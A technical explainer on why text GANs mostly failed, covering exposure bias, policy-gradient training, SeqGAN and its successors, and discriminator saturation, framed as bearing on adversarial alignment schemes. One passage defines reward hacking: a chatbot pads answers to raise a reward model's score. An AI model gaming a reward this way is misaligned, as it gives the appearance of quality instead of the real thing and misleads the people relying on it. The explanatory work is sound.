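# Why text GANs mostly failed, and what that predicts for adversarial alignment schemes

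## What is a text GAN, and what was it meant to fix?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn in competition. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from real data and not from the generator. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method with experiments on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. In a text GAN, the generator writes sentences, and the discriminator learns to tell them from sentences that people wrote. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers built many text GANs, mostly to fix a flaw in the ordinary way of training language models, but ordinary training went on to beat nearly all of them.

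### Maximum likelihood training

An autoregressive language model writes one word at a time. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For any prefix, meaning the words so far, the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A sampling program draws a word from those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sentence is then the product of the probabilities of its words:

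$$q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In a toy language with only three sentences, "It is raining" makes up half of all real text, "It is snowing" 30 percent and "It is hailing" 20 percent. A perfect model gives "It" and "is" a probability of 1 each, then gives "raining" 0.5, "snowing" 0.3 and "hailing" 0.2.

Maximum likelihood training fits a model by raising the probability $q$ it gives to each next word of real text. The loss is the sum of $-\log q$ over those words. If the model gives "hailing" a probability of 0.2, the word adds 1.61 to the loss each time it appears. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. Every word of every training sentence adds such a term, so the model gets a correction at each step. In their survey *Neural Text Generation*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), whose group had built text GANs, still credited maximum likelihood with faster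 convergence and more robust training than its rivals.

After training, a user can change how varied the output is by adjusting the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At temperature 1, the toy probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, so hail appears less often. Lower temperatures give safer but more repetitive text, while higher temperatures give more varied text with more mistakes.

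### Exposure bias

During maximum likelihood training, the prefix always comes from real text, but during generation it is the model's own earlier output. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) pointed out that an early mistake can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, where further mistakes are likely. If a model writes "the the", for example, almost nothing in its training text shows how to continue. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

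Theory from imitation learning, the study of machines that copy an expert's decisions, gives bounds on how much a model's errors can accumulate. If a model makes an average error of $\epsilon$ per word on real prefixes, its total error over a text of $T$ words of its own lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. At one error per hundred words, a hundred-word text could have anywhere from one wrong word to all hundred.

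Researchers dispute where real models fall in that range. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a Wikipedia-trained model prefixes from either real text or its own output, and compared the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better. But with prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio between the two conditions stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 on five automatic measures of quality and diversity. Even after a prefix of shuffled words, the model recovered and wrote fairly good text.

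Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it write texts of up to 512 tokens and measured how far its probabilities at each step strayed from those of an "oracle" model that stood in for real language. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the text's length. But the oracle was another copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia, so it may be a poor standard when the preceding text is strange.

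A later theoretical result may explain part of the disagreement. Earlier work found that maximum likelihood has no error that grows with length if the family of models can represent the true distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work and proves that when the family is too weak for this, the learned model can be worse than the best one available by a factor that grows with length. It also proves that no objective that only adds up a loss over single words avoids this problem. If this explanation is right, exposure bias was probably a bigger problem for the small recurrent networks of 2015 than it is for large models.

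Nobody had these measurements in 2015, and researchers went straight to remedies. The first was scheduled sampling, the proposal of Bengio and colleagues. At each training step the program flips a coin and feeds the model either the real previous word or the model's own guess, with the share of guesses rising as training goes on. In image captioning this lifted a standard score for word overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. (Feeding the model nothing except its own guesses from the start cut the score to 11.2.)

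Scheduled sampling keeps the same target word whatever the model has just written. Ranzato and colleagues gave an example in which the real sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". Training then pushes it to write "walk" again. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that the flaw is built into the objective. When all prefixes are the model's own, scheduled sampling rewards a model that ignores the preceding words and learns only which words are common at each position.

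A better remedy would be to score the sentences the model itself writes. In translation, a program can do this by counting overlaps with a human translation, but for a poem or a chat reply there is often no reference to compare with. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an early and much-imitated text GAN, proposed learning the score instead, using a discriminator that can judge any sentence. The generator trains on its own output, so the mismatch between training and use should disappear.

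### The game and its solution

Write $p$ for the distribution of real sentences, $q$ for the generator's, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate that sentence $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues set up this game, written here for sentences:

$$\min_{q}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The discriminator raises the total by giving real sentences a high $D$ and generated ones a low $D$. The generator lowers it by writing sentences that get a high $D$.

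Now hold the generator fixed and look at one sentence. Its contribution is $p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x)=q(x)/(1-D(x))$, and so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

A sentence gets a high score if it is more common in real text than in the generator's output, however rare it is overall. Suppose a generator for the toy language overdoes the rain and never mentions hail:

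| Sentence | Real text, $p$ | Generator, $q$ | Score, $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.385 |
| It is snowing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It is hailing | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are exactly right. Rain should become rarer and snow more common, and hail, which the generator never mentions, has the highest score. But the generator learns only from the scores of sentences it has written, and it never writes "It is hailing", so the score of 1 for that sentence has no effect on it. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because one training sentence in five is about hail, and each one raises the probability of "hailing".

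A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a real generator would eventually write about hail, but that helps little if the chance is one in ten million.

Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore minimizes the objective by matching the data exactly, $q=p$. At that point $D^*$ is one half for every sentence, and the discriminator can do no better than guess. In the toy language, the objective is −1.20 with the faulty generator and would be −1.39, its minimum, with a perfect one.

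The convergence proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every change in the generator, and small updates made directly to the probabilities $q(x)$. Under direct updates, hail would recover first, because the objective falls most steeply there. Actual training instead adjusts a network's weights using samples, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee does not cover that case. Goodfellow (2017) added in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. An image generator receives both a score and its gradient, the direction in which a slight change to the picture would raise the score. A text generator chooses discrete words, and the gradient cannot pass through that choice, which is why SeqGAN turned to reinforcement learning.

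### Covering all modes, or seeking some

There was a second argument for adversarial training, and it has nothing to do with prefixes. It turns on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, whose value depends on the order in which one takes them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

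The first is the forward KL divergence, which maximum likelihood training minimises. It averages over real text, so it penalises a model for leaving out anything that real text contains. The second is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's own output and penalises the model for writing anything that real text does not contain. For the generator with no hail, the forward divergence is infinite and the reverse divergence is 0.29.

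The difference matters most when the model is too simple for the data. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates this with data that form two humps, or modes, and a model that can form only one. A model trained with forward KL spreads over both humps and so places much of its output in the empty space between them, while a model trained with reverse KL fits one hump and misses the other.

Huszár used this to argue that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for producing natural-looking text. A human reader notices a sentence that nobody would write, but not that other sentences are missing. This judgement resembles reverse KL, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the GAN game behaves more like reverse KL than forward KL. The argument is good for single samples, but it concedes that variety may suffer. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues) supports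 this concern, finding that training with reverse KL reduces the diversity of a language model's output. Goodfellow warned, though, against blaming the divergence for mode collapse, the narrowing of a GAN's output to a few kinds of sample, because GANs that minimise forward KL also drop modes.

### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a system from scores on what it does. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next word, so the policy is the model itself. For example, after "It is", the model picks "snowing" with probability 0.2. The reward is the score, and for text it is usually given only once the sentence is complete.

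A reward model is a trained model whose score serves as the reward. A developer might show people thousands of pairs of chatbot answers, record which answer they prefer, and train a network to predict their choices. The discriminator of a text GAN is also a reward model in this sense, but it is trained to predict whether a person wrote the text rather than which answer people prefer.

Reward hacking happens when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. If the people in the example tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model will have learned to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers.

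On-policy distillation now gives developers a way to treat exposure bias that avoids much of this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a student model writing a text while a teacher model, often a larger one, supplies its own probabilities for each next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, and distillation to having every move graded. The post cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose small model reached 74.4 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 hours of processor time with distillation, compared with 67.6 percent after 17,920 hours with reinforcement learning.

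The method needs a teacher that already behaves as the student should. Much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, concerns tasks that have no such teacher, and several of its proposals set models against each other instead. Adversarial reward modelling trains a reward model against the policy it scores, or against examples built to fool it. In red-team-versus-target training, an attacker model learns to write prompts that make a target model misbehave, while the target learns to withstand them. Debate has two models argue over an answer before a judge, whose decision determines their reward. These schemes are comparable to text GANs because in each, one model learns from another model's judgment.

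## How can a discriminator teach a generator that outputs discrete words?

An image generator takes a list of random numbers $z$ and computes a picture $x=G_\theta(z)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Every step from the weights to the pixels, and from the pixels to the discriminator's score, is smooth arithmetic. The chain rule therefore gives the effect of a small change in any weight on the score:

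$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor gives, for each pixel, how much the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The second gives how much the pixel would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, multiplies the two. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so the generator gets 12,288 pieces of feedback from a single picture.

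With text, the second factor is either zero or undefined. In the toy language, a program can pick the word after "It is" by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 it writes "raining", from 0.5 to 0.8 "snowing", and above that "hailing". Suppose it draws 0.6 and a change in the weights lifts the probability of "raining" from 0.50 to 0.51. The program still writes "snowing" and the score stays the same, so the derivative is zero. The word changes only when the boundary passes 0.6, and it changes in a single jump, where no derivative exists. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, state that the gradients reaching the generator are always zero.

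The first factor is not much use either. A discriminator turns each word into a list of numbers and can compute which small change to those numbers would raise its score. But as Yu and colleagues pointed out, the vocabulary probably has no word that matches the changed numbers.

### The policy gradient, line by line

The score of one sentence jumps, but the average score over everything the generator might write changes smoothly with its probabilities. SeqGAN and most of its successors optimise that average. Write $R(x)$ for the reward of sentence $x$, here the discriminator's score, and $q_\theta$ for the generator's distribution:

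$$J(\theta)=\sum_x q_\theta(x)\,R(x)$$

The discriminator stays frozen while the generator updates, so only $q_\theta$ depends on the weights:

$$\nabla J=\sum_x R(x)\,\nabla q_\theta(x)$$

This sum runs over every possible sentence. With 5,000 words in the vocabulary and 20 in the sentence, there are about $10^{74}$ of them. To estimate the sum from samples, one has to rewrite it as an average over what the generator writes. The derivative of a logarithm does this. Since $\nabla\log q=\nabla q/q$, it follows that $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\log q$, and so

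$$\nabla J=\sum_x q_\theta(x)\,R(x)\,\nabla\log q_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla\log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

A batch of $m$ sampled sentences then gives an estimate:

$$\nabla J\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(x^{(i)})\,\nabla\log q_\theta(x^{(i)})$$

The probability of a sentence is a product over its words, so its logarithm is a sum, and each word contributes its own term:

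$$\nabla\log q_\theta(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log q_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Ronald Williams published this estimator, called REINFORCE, in 1992. It needs no derivative of the sampling step or of the discriminator, because the reward enters only as a number. Maximum likelihood training uses the same gradient, $\nabla\log q_\theta(x)$, on each training sentence. A policy gradient therefore amounts to maximum likelihood training on the generator's own sentences, each weighted by its reward.

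The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, but single samples vary widely. For example, the faulty generator's rain sentences in the toy language score 0.385 and its snow sentences 0.6, so training should make rain rarer. The table shows what one sampled sentence adds to the gradient for the softmax score of "raining".

| Sentence drawn | How often | Push on "raining" | Push after subtracting 0.428 from the reward |
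|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 80% | +0.077 | −0.009 |
| It is snowing | 20% | −0.480 | −0.138 |
| Average | | −0.034 | −0.034 |

Four in five samples update the generator in the wrong direction, because any positive reward makes the sampled sentence more likely. The average update is correct only because the rarer snow sentences produce larger updates. The standard deviation of a single sample is 0.22, more than six times the true average. Averaging over a batch of 64 reduces it to 0.028, which is still nearly as large as the true average.

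The last column shows the usual cure, which is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. Here $b$ is the generator's average score. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\sum_x b\,\nabla q_\theta(x)=b\,\nabla\sum_x q_\theta(x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$. In the toy case it cuts the variance about nineteenfold, and both kinds of sample now push the generator in the right direction. Real generators face a much harder problem than one choice among three words. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) say in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance of this kind of estimator grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample.

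### SeqGAN, step by step

SeqGAN uses this estimator in a training loop. Its generator is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. Its discriminator is a convolutional network, which detects telltale runs of words and gives each finished sentence a single score. The algorithm is as follows.

1. Train the generator on real text by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample sentences from the generator, and train the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
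3. Sample a new sentence, estimate a reward for each of its words, and update the generator with the policy gradient.
4. Sample fresh sentences, as many as there are real ones, and train the discriminator again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the generator stops improving.

Step 3 needs a reward for each word, but the discriminator scores only whole sentences. SeqGAN fills the gap with Monte Carlo completion. To value the word at position $t$, the program keeps the first $t$ words, has the generator finish the sentence $N$ times, and averages the discriminator's scores:

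$$Q_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(x_1,\dots,x_t,\ \text{completion } n\big)$$

For the last word, $Q_T$ is the score of the sentence. The update then uses $\sum_t Q_t\,\nabla\log q_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. If completions of "The minister denied" average 0.4 and completions of "The minister denied purple" average 0.05, "denied" gets a reward of 0.4 and "purple" gets only 0.05. This method takes more computation, because with 16 completions per position, a 20-word sentence needs 304 extra samples, each of which the discriminator must score. The values also depend on the generator, since a weak one will complete a good opening badly and so lower its value.

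The ratio of step 3 to step 4 also matters. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each round of discriminator training, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when they updated the discriminator after every pass of the generator, using several fresh sets of generated sentences.

### Two ways for a reward to be sparse

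Rewards are sparse when too few steps, or too few samples, receive a score that the learner can use to work out what to change. Text GANs have both problems.

A single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which word caused it. Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018), in *MaskGAN*, describe a generator that writes every word perfectly until it produces one that doesn't belong. The sentence is then plainly fake, and a score for the whole sentence penalizes the good words along with the bad one. This credit assignment problem gets worse as the text gets longer. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, observed that earlier text GANs had reported results only for short texts, mostly under 20 words.

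The other shortage arises when almost no sample scores well. Suppose for simplicity that a sentence earns either a reward or nothing, and that 1 percent of the generator's sentences earn one. A batch of 64 then has a 53 percent chance ($0.99^{64}$) of containing no rewarded sentence. If one sentence in a thousand earns a reward, that chance rises to 94 percent, and a batch would need about 3,000 sentences to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one that does. Length also makes this worse. If each word has an 80 percent chance of being acceptable, about 1.2 percent of 20-word sentences have no bad word, but only about one 40-word sentence in 7,500.

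Real discriminators give small positive scores instead of zeros, but that helps little if the scores are nearly equal. Subtracting a baseline then leaves almost no signal to learn from, and without a baseline the generator reinforces whatever it happened to write. Che, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* that this situation is very common in GAN training, and concluded that even a carefully chosen baseline could not solve it. Monte Carlo completion cannot solve it either, because it derives each word's score from the scores of completed sentences. When every completion scores near zero, so does every word.

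### Scoring words instead of sentences

One remedy is to have the discriminator score each word, as MaskGAN (Fedus et al.) does with a fill-in-the-blank task. MaskGAN blanks out part of a real text, the generator fills the gaps from left to right, and the discriminator estimates the probability that each word is the original. The reward for a word is the logarithm of that estimate plus the discounted rewards for later words, so a word that looks good now earns less if it leads to unconvincing words later.

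The blanks also ease the other shortage, because much of the text is real, which keeps the generator close to sensible sentences and makes the discriminator's task harder. But the discriminator must also receive the original text with its blanks. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a sentence containing "director director". Either word could be the fake (the real text might read "associate director" or "director expertly"), and without the original context their discriminator gave both the same probability, so the generator did not get the right penalty for the repetition.

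MaskGAN also trains a value estimator, a network that predicts the coming reward from the words so far. This prediction serves as a baseline for each position, which cut the variance of the gradient about tenfold. The scheme is elaborate because it has to learn this extra prediction and also train the generator by maximum likelihood twice, first as a language model and then on filling in the blanks. The second round alone involved a search over 500 training runs.

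A discriminator can also score words during left-to-right generation by judging each prefix. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) notes that such a discriminator may be harder to train than one that reads whole sentences, though it takes much less computation than Monte Carlo completion.

LeakGAN, developed by Guo and colleagues, gives the generator the discriminator's features as well as its score. These features are a list of numbers, 1,720 in one experiment, that the discriminator extracts from the sentence just before it calculates the score. The generator receives them at every word. A module called the Manager turns them into a goal, which is a direction in feature space, and a second module, the Worker, combines the goal with its own calculations to choose the next word. Training rewards the Manager for goals that match how the features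 change over the next four words in high-scoring sentences, and the Worker for moving the features towards the goal.

This gives the generator guidance throughout a sentence instead of one number at the end. But the generator then depends on the discriminator's internal features even while it generates text, and there are two modules to train separately. Lu and colleagues, whose group also built LeakGAN, reported that it handled long text better but introduced new kinds of mode collapse.

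### Getting a signal out of bad samples

Even when every sentence in a batch scores badly, some score higher than others, and several methods use these differences. Lu and colleagues give an example with two real sentences and three generated ones. One discriminator gives the generated sentences $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$, while another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Both rank the sentences the same way, but only the second set of scores is large enough to train a generator.

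*Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li et al., 2017) introduced RankGAN, which builds ranking into the discriminator. Its ranker computes features for a generated sentence and some human-written ones, and measures how closely each resembles another human-written sentence, used as a reference. A softmax converts these similarities into shares of the total, and the reward is the generated sentence's share, averaged over several references. Each comparison needs extra real sentences, which makes RankGAN slower than SeqGAN. RankGAN still scores only finished sentences, so it keeps Monte Carlo completion.

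Guo and colleagues found a way to use ranks that takes less computation. LeakGAN sorts the scores in each batch and replaces them with fixed values that depend only on rank. In a batch of 64, the best sentence gets 0.997, the 32nd gets 0.5 and the worst gets 0.002, however low the original scores were. This keeps the gradient from vanishing, but the rewards no longer reflect the overall quality of the batch, so the best sentence in a batch of gibberish gets the same reward as the best sentence in a batch of good prose.

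Che and colleagues' MaliGAN keeps the relative differences between scores. It weights each sentence by $D/(1-D)$ and divides by the sum of these weights over the batch. Suppose three sentences score 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. As raw rewards these are close to zero, but the normalised weights are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. MaliGAN then subtracts the average weight, so training pushes the probability of the best sentence clearly up and the probabilities of the other two down.

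The weighting is risky when $D$ is close to 1, because $D/(1-D)$ then grows without limit. If one sentence in a batch of 64 scores 0.99 and the rest score 0.5, it takes 61 percent of the total weight. For long texts, Che and colleagues therefore had the generator complete only the last words of real sentences at first, then take over more of each sentence as training proceeded. They continued maximum likelihood training on the real part.

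### Blending words instead of choosing one

Gumbel-softmax relaxation avoids the policy gradient altogether by making the choice of word smooth. It starts from a known trick for sampling. Take the logarithm of each word's probability $\pi_i$, add a random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and choose the word with the largest total. This picks each word with exactly its probability $\pi_i$. All the randomness now sits in $g_i$, outside the network, and the only step without a useful derivative is taking the maximum. Jang and colleagues replaced that step with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

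$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose the random numbers for the toy probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3. "Snowing" then has the largest total, so ordinary sampling would pick it. At $\tau=1$, the formula instead gives a blend of 30 percent "raining", 55 percent "snowing" and 15 percent "hailing". This blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass from the discriminator to the generator, as they do for images.

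But real text never contains a word that is 55 percent "snowing". The gradient is computed for the blend, so it is a biased estimate of the gradient for actual words. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the blend 99.7 percent "snowing", nearly a single word, but the variance of the gradient grows again at low temperatures. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. They also proposed a "straight-through" version, which passes on only the winning word but computes the gradient as if it had passed on the blend.

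Blends can also let a GAN's discriminator identify generated text without learning anything about language. Real text is encoded as one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the actual word and 0 for all others, while blends contain fractions. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, describes an earlier character-level system with this weakness, whose discriminator compared one-hot vectors with the generator's softmax output. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato blurred the real data as well, leaving about 0.9 on the correct character. If the generator also takes its own blends as the prefix for the next word, it trains on input that it will never receive in use, which brings back a mismatch much like exposure bias.

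Jang and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and choices among ten options, and it did well. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato used it in a GAN that generated strings of up to 12 characters, such as "x+x-x/x". Some of the strings were nearly correct and others were jumbled. Lu and colleagues found that, on real sentences, GANs of this type were much less reliable than the SeqGAN family and seldom produced readable text.

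Later estimators were designed to have low variance without the bias. REBAR and RELAX use the discriminator's response to a blended sentence as a baseline for REINFORCE, then add a correction that keeps the gradient estimate right on average. *ReGAN* (Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues, 2018) compared all three on strings that alternate between "x" and an arithmetic operator. With strings of three symbols, RELAX had the lowest variance and learned fastest. With strings of 15, it did slightly worse than plain REINFORCE, and the variance measurements were too noisy to compare the estimators.

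### Maximum likelihood as a policy gradient

All these methods look for a good reward to put into the policy gradient, and for one choice of reward the policy gradient turns into maximum likelihood training. Let the reward be the ratio of a sentence's probability in real text to its probability under the generator, $R(x)=p(x)/q_\theta(x)$, and treat it as a fixed number during the update. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\nabla\log q_\theta(x)\right]=\sum_x q_\theta(x)\frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\nabla\log q_\theta(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\log q_\theta(x)$$

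The generator's probability cancels, leaving the average of $\nabla\log q_\theta(x)$ over real text, which is the maximum likelihood gradient. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues, who credit the result to Che and colleagues, conclude that the important difference between GAN training and maximum likelihood training is that a GAN has to learn its rewards.

The ratio also explains why MaliGAN weights samples by $D/(1-D)$. The ideal discriminator is $D^*=p/(p+q)$, so $D^*/(1-D^*)=p/q$. With a perfect discriminator, MaliGAN would on average follow the maximum likelihood gradient, but it would need an extra network and a great deal of sampling to do so.

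This reward gives the same average update as maximum likelihood training, but the individual updates can differ greatly in size. Suppose the toy generator writes "It is hailing" once in ten million sentences, while real text contains it once in five. The reward for that sentence is then 0.2 divided by one ten-millionth, or two million. The generator would typically write millions of sentences before it received that reward, and would then take one enormous step. Maximum likelihood training draws its samples from real text, so its steps are of ordinary size. SeqGAN's reward cannot exceed 1, so it avoids the enormous step but cannot make up for how rarely the generator writes the sentence.

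A learned reward would need some advantage to make up for this drawback. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can generalise. It can give a high score to a good sentence outside the training set, whereas maximum likelihood training directly raises the probability only of sentences in the set. The suggestion is reasonable, but the discriminator learns from the same real sentences as the language model, so it can help only if it generalises better than the language model does.

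### Why nearly every system started from maximum likelihood

Before any training, a generator picks words at random, so the longer its output, the less likely it is to earn a reward. Balagopalan and colleagues used strings made from five symbols. A random string of three symbols follows the pattern of their training data 3.2 percent of the time, so a batch of 64 would usually contain a couple that do. A random string of 15 follows it about once in 1.9 million tries. The odds are far worse in English, which has thousands of words.

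Maximum likelihood training does not depend on such luck. Lu and colleagues compare it to imitation learning in which the reward is always 1. After this training, some of the generator's sentences score better than others, and the discriminator's scores can then guide further training.

Experiments support this. When Yu and colleagues stopped SeqGAN's pretraining after 20 epochs (passes through the training data), well before it had converged, adversarial training improved the generator slowly and unstably. The discriminator confidently rejected everything, so nearly every word got the same low reward. Balagopalan and colleagues needed one epoch of pretraining for strings of three symbols and three epochs for strings of 15. They wrote that without pretraining, their estimators "simply cannot learn". They said SeqGAN needed 120 epochs of pretraining for a collection of Barack Obama's speeches.

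Some systems kept using maximum likelihood training after the adversarial phase began. LeakGAN ran one epoch of it after every 15 adversarial epochs, partly to stop the generator from drifting too far from the maximum likelihood solution. Other systems limited the drift by using small learning rates or running only a few adversarial epochs. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues thought that staying so close to that solution was the likely reason text GANs had improved so little on ordinary language models. They trained a text GAN without pretraining, using a score for every word, very large batches and restraints on the discriminator.

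## Why does the discriminator win, and why does the generator repeat itself?

The discriminator has the easier task because it needs only one reliable sign that a sentence is fake, while the generator has to get every word right. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observed in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the discriminator overpowers the generator more often than the reverse. In practice, generators learn less from a stronger discriminator, even though its scores are more accurate and should help them learn more. Lu and colleagues found this odd.

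### When real and generated samples barely overlap

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained this for images. An image generator might turn 100 random numbers into 12,288 pixel values, in which case its pictures form a thin surface in the space of all possible pictures, like a curved sheet of paper in a room. Real photographs probably lie on a thin surface too, because most arrangements of pixels look like noise. Two such sheets may cross along a line, but that line contains practically none of the pictures on either sheet.

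Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, one that gives 1 to essentially every real picture and 0 to every generated one. The discriminator's score is flat around nearly every picture, so slightly changing a generated picture does not change its score, and the generator gets a gradient of zero. This holds however close the two surfaces are, so the generator can stop learning even when its pictures are excellent.

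A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its scores and slopes are off by less than $\epsilon$, the generator's gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ measures how strongly the pictures change with the generator's weights. The gradient therefore shrinks towards zero as the discriminator improves.

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100 percent in fewer than 50 updates. Its error fell just as quickly against the 25-epoch generator, even though that generator's pictures were remarkably good. Over 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude. A developer therefore has to guess how much training, including any head start, will make the discriminator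 accurate without leaving the generator too small a gradient to learn from.

A softmax gives every sentence some probability, so the two distributions always overlap and the proof does not carry over directly to text. But the overlap can be very small. The ideal score $p/(p+q)$ is 0.001 when a sentence is 999 times as probable under the generator as in real text. Small errors on each word quickly compound to such ratios. If each word of a 20-word sentence is 1.4 times as probable under the generator as in real text, the whole sentence is about 840 times as probable.

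### The arithmetic of saturation

A discriminator computes a number $a$, called the logit, and converts it to a score $D=1/(1+e^{-a})$. In the original game the generator minimises $\log(1-D)$, whose derivative with respect to $a$ is $-D$, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the discriminator confidently rejects a sample. Goodfellow and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed minimising $-\log D$ instead, whose derivative is $-(1-D)$.

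| Score, $D$ | Logit, $a$ | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, alternative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

With the original loss, the worst samples produce the smallest corrections. The alternative loss reverses this, but the table covers only the step from the loss to the logit. The gradient still has to pass through the rest of the discriminator to reach the picture. When Arjovsky and Bottou measured the complete gradient under the alternative loss, it grew and became noisier as the discriminator trained, and updating the generator with it made the pictures noticeably worse. They also proved that random errors in a near-perfect discriminator can give these updates infinite variance. The proof assumes that errors in the score and errors in its slope are unrelated, an assumption they conceded is too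 strong.

The alternative loss also changes what the generator is minimising. With an ideal discriminator, its gradient is that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first term is the reverse KL divergence, which hardly penalises a generator for leaving things out. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes the generator away from the data. The cure for vanishing gradients may therefore encourage mode collapse, though Goodfellow's warning against blaming the divergence applies here too.

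### When the score is a reward

A text GAN that uses a policy gradient never differentiates the discriminator, so a flat score does no harm in itself. The generator learns from differences between its samples' scores, and these are tiny when all the scores are near zero. If two sentences score 0.001 and 0.002, subtracting their average leaves −0.0005 and +0.0005. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 would leave −0.1 and +0.1, a signal 200 times as large. Using the logarithm of the score as the reward, as MaskGAN does, avoids this problem, because the logarithms of 0.001 and 0.002 are as far apart as those of 0.4 and 0.8.

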